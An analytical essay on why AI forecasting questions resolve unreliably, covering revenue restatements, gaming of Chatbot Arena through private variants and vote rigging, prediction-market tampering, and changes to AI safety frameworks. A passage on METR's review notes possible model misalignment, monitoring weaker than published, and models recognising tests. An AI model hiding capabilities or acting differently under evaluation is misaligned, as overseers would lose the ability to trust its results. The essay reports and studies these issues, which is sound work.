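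In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). On 29 September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reported for Axios that it had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, to almost $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, also put the September figure at almost $50 billion.

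The figures differ because of how they count sales through partners such as cloud providers, not because OpenAI lost customers in those nine days. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI model and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. For certain partner sales, OpenAI would record $80 of revenue. The company is left with $80 either way, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure is OpenAI's sales restated by Anthropic's method, because investors had wanted to compare the two companies. The September report did not mention this.

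The restatement may also explain much of the reported growth. An increase of 70% to almost $70 billion implies a starting point of about $41 billion, close to the August figure. If that starting point used OpenAI's usual method, growth by that method was about 21%, from $41 billion to $50 billion.

A question on whether OpenAI's annualised revenue would exceed $60 billion in September could therefore have resolved Yes on 30 September and No on 9 October. The method matters less for Anthropic, whose revenue would be 6% to 10% lower if it counted only its own share of partner sales, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

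Todd also scored revenue forecasts in October. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd counted $100 billion by July and concluded that the superforecasters had been too cautious. His total did not depend on the inflated $70 billion figure, which first appeared at the end of September, and is consistent with Anthropic's $65 billion in July plus roughly $40 billion for OpenAI.

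That sum still mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic's part includes the partners' share. Subtracting 6% to 10% from Anthropic's part leaves $58.5–61.1 billion, which brings the combined total to $98.5–101.1 billion. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was too low under either method. If they had forecast $100 billion, the choice of method could have decided whether revenue had passed their figure by July.

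### First figures and revised ones

A publisher may also revise a figure because better data arrive, even if the definition stays the same. Economists call the version of a data series published on a particular date its vintage. A complete reference to a number therefore includes both the period it describes and its publication date.

The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo provide an example from their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measures they could count. They added a note in July that, with more data, the figure was closer to 75%. If progress kept to a constant pace, an event that the scenario put 24 months after its start would happen after

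- 24 / 0.65 ≈ 37 months, using the February estimate;
- 24 / 0.75 = 32 months, using the July estimate.

The revision brings the event forward by five months. A question on whether the estimate was at least 70% would resolve No from the first figure and Yes from the revised one. Both figures now appear on the same page, and the original is still in bold.

The date may not be enough to identify the figure either, because Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated it in two ways in February. Averaging over individual predictions instead of groups of related predictions gave 75% before any new data arrived, though they considered this a worse indicator. A reader who found "75%" without an explanation could not tell whether it came from the July data or from this February calculation.

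If a question resolves on the first published figure, a resolver can settle it immediately and later revisions cannot change the answer. The revised figure is usually closer to the truth, but the publisher may revise it again. Constantin reported that, after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed five of the figures it had published for the model. Someone who resolved a question from the launch-day page could have used a number that OpenAI had already replaced.

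## Scores and sources that are gamed

Most of the changes described so far happened without anyone wanting a particular answer to a forecasting question. The Census Bureau reworded its survey to capture more uses of AI, and Epoch corrected FrontierMath because some answers were wrong. But a high score helps to sell a model, and a market pays whoever predicts the score correctly, so some people have a reason to cheat. They can do it in three ways:

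- A developer raises its model's score without improving the ability that the score stands for.
- Somebody alters what the source publishes, for example by casting fake votes or editing a map.
- A trader learns the reading before the public does and bets on it.

Inflated scores and altered sources can change the answer to a question. Trading on advance knowledge leaves the answer correct but takes money from people without it.

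### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can unintentionally train a model on the answers to a test like SWE-bench Verified, but testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result is deliberate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers did this on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined records of about 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used 5,800 comparisons collected from the site in early 2025 to find models missing from the public leaderboard. Meta had 27 of these private models on the main site in March 2025 alone, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main site, and academic labs had none. Arena did not require developers to publish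 the results of private tests, so a company could try many versions and show the public only the best one.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few comparisons.

Developers whose models appear more often also receive more of the visitors' prompts, which are useful for training. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single model from either company could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while models from the startup Reka reached at most 3.3%.

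Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, and that the researchers had put them at 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models with downloadable weights under other licences, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the distribution was fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that large labs often have several of the best.

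To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts on which a language model judges the answers. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment, so the gain might not carry over to its leaderboard. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows how a developer could make a model much better on Arena-style prompts without making it much better at anything else.

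### How much the best of many versions gains

Even a company that tests identical models will get different scores, because each score comes from a limited sample of votes. If it publishes only the highest, it will on average publish a score that is too high. With N versions whose measured scores have a standard deviation of σ, and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a single test is

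gain ≈ c(N) × σ

where c(N) is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few versions, and the rest depends on σ.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation (σ) of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen this spread, so the simulation cannot establish how much companies actually gained.

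Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This estimate seems to count only luck. The score of a model that wins half of 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would start roughly 14 points too high. New votes remove this kind of error, but not a real difference in how much voters like two versions.

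Cohere's tests on the live site included both situations:

| Models tested | Scores | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,069 and 1,052 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,097 and 1,059 | 9 |

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, as one would expect. But chance alone would rarely produce the 38-point gap between the different versions, which is about 2.2 times its standard error if the published intervals are the usual 95% ones. Arena might not object to such a gap, since it says that helping developers find their best model is good. Whether the gap counts as gaming depends on whether the version Arena's voters prefer is also better at the work people want it for.

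### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place. Small print in the announcement said that the score belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation, so voters had not ranked the model that people could download. When Arena later tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd.

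Arena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as Arena expected and should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked, and changed its policy to require fair and reproducible evaluations. Suppose a forecaster had been asked in March whether Llama 4 would reach the top ten. Unless the question said which version counted, the correct answer would have been Yes on the day of the release and No a week later.

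Later that month, in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That claim is hard to reconcile with Maverick's second place. Arena also said it would mark retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list had 47. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would call the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena did not accept the researchers' main proposals, to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time.

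The provisional label accounts for luck, but not for a developer choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit since. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) still relied on the 2025 findings to argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Arena's public changelog has made its method changes easier to follow, but counting private models would require a new sample of comparisons.

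### Fake votes

Outsiders can also attack the leaderboard through its votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena and estimated that roughly a thousand votes could promote a favoured model or demote a competitor if the site had no bot protection or other defences.

Chatbot Arena calculates all its ratings together, so a vote between two models can affect the rank of a third. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million historical votes to show that an attacker who exploited this could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes. Voting only when the target model appeared would be slower, because Arena had more than 190 models at the time and each appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons.

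These numbers are small because neighbouring models are often only a few points apart. Suppose a model has 20,000 genuine votes and wins half of them against equally strong opponents. Adding 400 fake votes in its favour would raise its win rate from 50% to 51%, which is worth about 7 points. That could change which model ranks first, even though only 2% of the votes are fake.

The effective defences made votes more expensive to fake. The study that produced the thousand-vote estimate covered several defences developed with Arena's developers, and calculated that they substantially raised the cost of an attack. The site was also adding logins and a test to keep out bots. The vote-rigging study, however, tried several defences and concluded that preventing such attacks would need continued work. Neither study manipulated the live leaderboard, so the results describe what was possible in early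 2025 and are not evidence that anyone did it.

### A map, a thermometer and a news report

The best-documented cases of interference with a market's source involve a war map, a weather station and a journalist. None of them concerns AI, but the markets worked the same way as those on AI leaderboards.

Traders on Polymarket staked $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. The market's rules, as Struct reproduces them, counted the town as captured if any part of a particular intersection was shaded red on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, even if Russia later lost control.

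Somebody at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) edited its map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance that had not happened. A Polymarket betting market paid out, and the edit then disappeared. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), ISW apologised for the edit, called it unauthorised and dated it to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the advance was on the map by 10:48 UTC on 15 November, at least half a day earlier.

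The motive is also uncertain. The institute's statement did not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and that a source said it had fired him. The institute did not confirm the firing. An unauthorised edit did coincide with a payout of up to 33,000% for a few traders. The institute now puts a note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final, so a resolver can at least avoid reading an unfinished version.

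The weather case began at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris, whose thermometer settled Polymarket's bets on the city's daily high. Its readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, took 12 minutes. Traders had staked about $1.4 million across the two days, more than double the usual amount for each. One trader won $14,000 on the first day and another won $20,000 on the second, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN.

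Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. The cause of the jumps in its readings remains unconfirmed. Amateur meteorologists and a private forecaster had noticed them quickly because they knew what readings to expect on a spring evening near Paris. On 19 April Polymarket switched to the station at another airport, Le Bourget. The switch protects later bets from someone who can reach the first sensor, but the second station could have the same weakness.

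In March 2026, Polymarket traders sent death threats to Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the Times of Israel, demanding that he rewrite a report their bets depended on. He had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground outside Jerusalem. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the threats. One message, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

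### Trading on a release before it happens

Employees of AI companies have an obvious advantage in markets on AI releases. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Nobody has shown that the owners of these accounts knew the date, and they may have guessed well.

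OpenAI confirmed one case, in which it fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets. It said that its policies prohibit this. The company disclosed neither the person's name nor the trades, so the trades may not have concerned a model release. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED, reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, all around OpenAI events such as the launches of Sora and GPT-5. Unusual Whales used signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet. These signs help identify trades worth investigating, but a new user who bets heavily without inside information would also show them.

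The largest case involves an AI company but not an AI release. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over bets on Google's annual list of popular searches. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that he had seen the confidential data in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million and made a $1.2 million profit. The market on the most searched person alone attracted over $57 million, according to Finance Magnates' *Google Employee's Near-Perfect Polymarket Bets End in Insider Trading Charges*.

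Google put the engineer on leave and said that he had broken company policy. Analytics Insight's *Google Engineer Accused in $1.2M Polymarket Insider Trade Probe* reported that Google also said the tool was available to all employees. That makes the problem harder to contain, because thousands of people could have known the answer to a public market's question.

The charges rely on a rule against trading on important nonpublic information obtained in breach of a duty, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Months earlier, Responsible Statecraft had quoted a writer who called the legal risks of insider trading on these markets "virtually non-existent".

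Insider trading makes a prediction market a poor standard for judging forecasters, even when it makes prices more accurate. Suppose insiders push the price from 30% to 90% two days before a model is released. The market would then get a Brier score of 0.01 and an outside forecaster at 30% would get 0.49, although the outsider may have used the public evidence well. Some people still welcome insiders because they improve accuracy, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms themselves have courted them for this reason. That argument has some force if the only aim is to know when a model will appear.

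Private testing on Arena can also let a developer know roughly where its model will rank before anyone else does, and the developer's employees could bet on the result. An insider may be able to influence the outcome as well, for instance by delaying a launch past a market's deadline.

### What it costs to move a reading

Whether interference pays depends on its cost and on the price of the bet. A share that costs p dollars pays $1 if the bet wins. If somebody stakes S dollars, spends C dollars on the interference and succeeds with probability q, then

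expected profit = q × (S / p) − S − C

In the Myrnohrad market, a profit of 33,000% implies a share price of about 0.3 cents. If a trader stakes $1,000 and spends $10,000 on the interference, a successful bet would return about $331,000, so a 3.3% chance of success would be enough to break even. Unlikely outcomes are therefore the most tempting to fake, if enough traders have bet against them. The formula leaves out the risk of prison, which is harder to ignore since the Google case.

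A trader can win only as much as others are willing to lose, so a larger market increases the temptation to manipulate its source without strengthening the source's defences. The Institute for the Study of War publishes its map for lawmakers, soldiers and journalists, and receives nothing from Polymarket's traders. It told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps. A maintainer in that position has no budget for protecting a number against people with a million dollars at stake, and may not even know the market exists.

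Some AI sources are in a similar position, particularly benchmarks that a few academics maintain in their spare time. Arena is better placed because it sells evaluations and can pay for security. But without defences, one person could cast a thousand votes in about 17 hours, at one minute each, and Polymarket's June market on the top AI model drew about $1 million.

Developers may be a bigger threat to AI leaderboards than bettors. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores. A developer therefore has far more to gain from a high rank than any trader does, and it can seek one through private testing without breaking a law or tampering with the site's votes.

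### The US rule on contracts that are easy to manipulate

Under US law, exchanges such as Kalshi may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, restated this duty in a 2026 advisory, along with the duty to monitor trading in real time, according to the law firm Katten (2026). The exchanges have to do most of the checking, and Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets* reports that guidance from March describes them as front-line regulators.

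The CFTC has been most specific about "mention markets", where people bet on whether somebody will say a certain word, meet someone or attend an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the agency warned in September that these markets carry a heightened risk of manipulation, which platforms must address before listing them. The risk arises because one person can decide the outcome. A contract on whether a company will release a model by Friday also deserves extra care, since a few executives choose the date.

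Separate rules govern which subjects are acceptable for contracts. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the CFTC proposed in June how to decide whether contracts are against the public interest, and on 4 December approved a final rule with a two-step test in place of blanket bans. A contract on an AI leaderboard could readily pass such a test and still be too easy to manipulate. The exchange has to judge that separately, by asking who can change the number and how much effort that would take.

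Exchanges have so far put much of their effort into preventing insider trading. Kalshi, for example, now requires traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work. That could stop an AI company's employee from betting on a launch, but it would not stop someone from tampering with a thermometer or map used to settle a bet. The listing duty applies only to registered exchanges, and Polymarket's international site, where traders bet on Myrnohrad, was not one. It also doesn't cover Metaculus or Manifold, where nobody wins money but a manipulated source can still distort a forecaster's record.

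## Safety thresholds that rest on tests and scales which change

A safety framework is an AI company's written policy on what it will do as its models become capable of serious harm. Like a forecasting question, it depends on a measurement and a threshold, but crossing the threshold is supposed to require the company to act. The company can also rewrite the threshold, the scale or the obligation.

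### From a test result to a decision

Most frameworks connect four things. Anthropic's early rules on biological weapons are an example:

- The danger is that somebody uses a model to make a weapon that could kill many people.
- The capability level describes a model that could significantly help a person with basic technical training to do this.
- The evaluation is a set of tests meant to show that a new model is still below that level.
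- The safeguards, required above that level, include filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of the model.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. The company had not established that the model had reached the capability level, but it could no longer clearly rule this out with its tests.

Such tests are much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. They usually consist of tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do, such as answering questions about laboratory methods, so a model that fails them probably can't help to build a weapon. But a model may pass and still be unable to help, because the real project also takes practical skill, materials and months of work.

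Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. The value of the result then depends on how often harmless models pass:

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 70% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the second row, the test is close to saturation, so a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. The company therefore has to use other evidence, such as its employees' opinions, to decide whether to release the model.

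### Anthropic's risk reports after the tests saturated

Anthropic's tests of whether a model can automate AI research have become less useful as models' scores approach the maximum. The company worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that safety work falls behind. A LessWrong user, wunan, quoted a critic who complained that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card, the report published with a new model, were close to saturation. wunan also quoted the card's survey of heavy users, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their productivity, but didn't believe the estimate.

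An experiment that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason for doubt. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied partly on a staff survey, concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

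The sample size alone leaves a lot of doubt. If a company asks n randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all of them answer No, the share of the whole staff who would answer Yes could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 16 employees this is 17%, and for 15 it is 18%, so one miscounted answer would hardly matter in a survey of that size. A badly framed question could matter much more, because it can push every answer in the same direction.

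Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but its report did not establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by the next report, on 14 August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document. The commentary describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR had summarised the February verdict as "very low", so readers could disagree about whether the level had changed. Outsiders cannot recalculate verbal levels like these because they have no published formula.

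The safeguards can also fail without the company noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without those filters. Anthropic then revised the verdict it had published on this risk in February. A forecasting question that resolved on the February verdict would have recorded a safety claim that the company later withdrew.

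### OpenAI's new risk levels

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. It published the first version in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, changing both the scale and the list of dangers:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
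| Main rule | Release only at Medium or below, after safeguards | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical |

OpenAI moved some dangers, including long-range autonomy and nuclear threats, to a list of research topics without full thresholds. It dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through other policies, such as its terms of use. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change and kept its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

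Removing the two lower levels made sense for a company that only needed to know when to add safeguards. But outsiders lost an early signal, because a move from Low to Medium had shown that a model was getting closer to a dangerous level.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had already surveyed people for forecasts on the old scale. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. One question, reproduced in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, was whether OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" scores, measured before it added safeguards to a model, would exceed those of its o1-preview model by the end of 2025. o1-preview had scored Low on model autonomy and cybersecurity, and Medium on the other two categories.

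The autonomy part of the question resolved Yes in Metaculus' version, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, which drew six forecasters. OpenAI had rated o3-mini Medium on autonomy on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed and about ten weeks before OpenAI abolished the Medium level.

If o3-mini had come out in May, OpenAI would not have had a Medium level or a category called model autonomy. A resolver who read the question literally would have had to answer No, even if the model was just as capable.

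The other categories show how much this depended on timing. A model needed a High score to exceed o1-preview on persuasion, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April, so no later model could produce a Yes, however persuasive it was.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. A resolver could reasonably count this towards the old category, which had included both subjects, but would then be treating a precautionary decision under the new framework as a pre-mitigation score under the old one.

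### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A company can also keep a test and its threshold but change what happens when a model crosses that threshold. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment.

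Anthropic mainly argued that it could not control the risk from AI by itself, because the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and might make the world no safer. Measurement was also a problem, because Anthropic's tests could not establish whether models that had come close to some of its thresholds had passed them (Anthropic, 2026).

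Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with regular risk reports, outside reviews and a roadmap of safety goals. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to keep those commitments.

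Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of Anthropic's decisions that seemed to contradict its stated concern about safety. He objected that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risk. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company does most for safety when it is among the leaders and can show competitors how to build AI responsibly. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's defence of the policy change as saying that the company needed flexibility.

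Flexibility is useful when a test is saturated, because a fixed rule could then make a company stop or continue based on a score that reveals little about danger. It is a weaker answer to Calvin, because the pause gave an alarming result serious consequences for Anthropic. Without the pause, a company that already judges its own tests also decides what should happen after a bad result.

The policy has kept changing since. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 for April and May 2026, and another version took effect in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A forecaster who asked in March whether a model would reach "Anthropic's AI research threshold" by the end of the year would need to say which version they meant.

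### METR's October review

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgement if the company gives them enough evidence. METR reviewed two parts of the August report and had very different access for each.

The first review covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and considered their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

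Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

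That conclusion makes the capability tests more important. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If limited capability is the main reason for calling the risk low, each stronger model weakens the argument, and a saturated test makes it hard to tell by how much.

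### The November assessment and its redactions

For the second part, METR looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
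- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but not yet "a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

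A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty, but it put the public statement on the reassuring side of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's separate assessment of the acceleration used internal data and staff interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

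The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval for that ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, includes only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

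The estimate also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models alone could fit a pattern of one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, but outsiders cannot test those models.

Even a precise factor of two would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with a whole period of about 19 months. The policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have made METR's ratio larger. Suppose the index had risen by 10 points a year over METR's baseline period, by 12 points a year in its best earlier stretch, and by 20 points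 a year now:

- Against METR's baseline, the acceleration is 20 / 10 = 2.0.
- Against the policy's baseline, it is 20 / 12 ≈ 1.7.

The second condition also leaves room for disagreement. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the old rate. That would meet a rule requiring overall progress to double mostly because of AI, but not a stricter rule requiring AI alone to double it.

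In informal polls, employees gave a much higher estimate of the speed-up from the best internal model, about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The two figures do not necessarily conflict. Cotra assumes that AI capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so doubling overall progress would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' work matter about equally in finding those methods, researchers must become faster by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find. The model is simple and its inputs are uncertain, but it shows why a company could not simply put staff poll answers into its threshold.

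METR was free to publish the highest-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can follow only part of its reasoning. The redacted parts include the reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

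Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of how a company doubled its rate of progress could help a competitor do the same, which would make the danger worse. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping these methods secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a particular redaction.

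METR's independence gives its judgement some weight. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies have given it free access to their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR did not use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

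In early November, three public assessments differed on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought that the July models had plausibly crossed it already. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment and had seen only the redacted public version, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A resolver could use the company's own publications to settle a forecasting question on whether Anthropic would *declare* the threshold crossed. To settle whether Anthropic *had* crossed it, the resolver would need to choose a baseline and trust evidence that few people have seen.

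### What laws and commitments require of outdated tests

The EU's AI Act addresses outdated tests most directly. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply.

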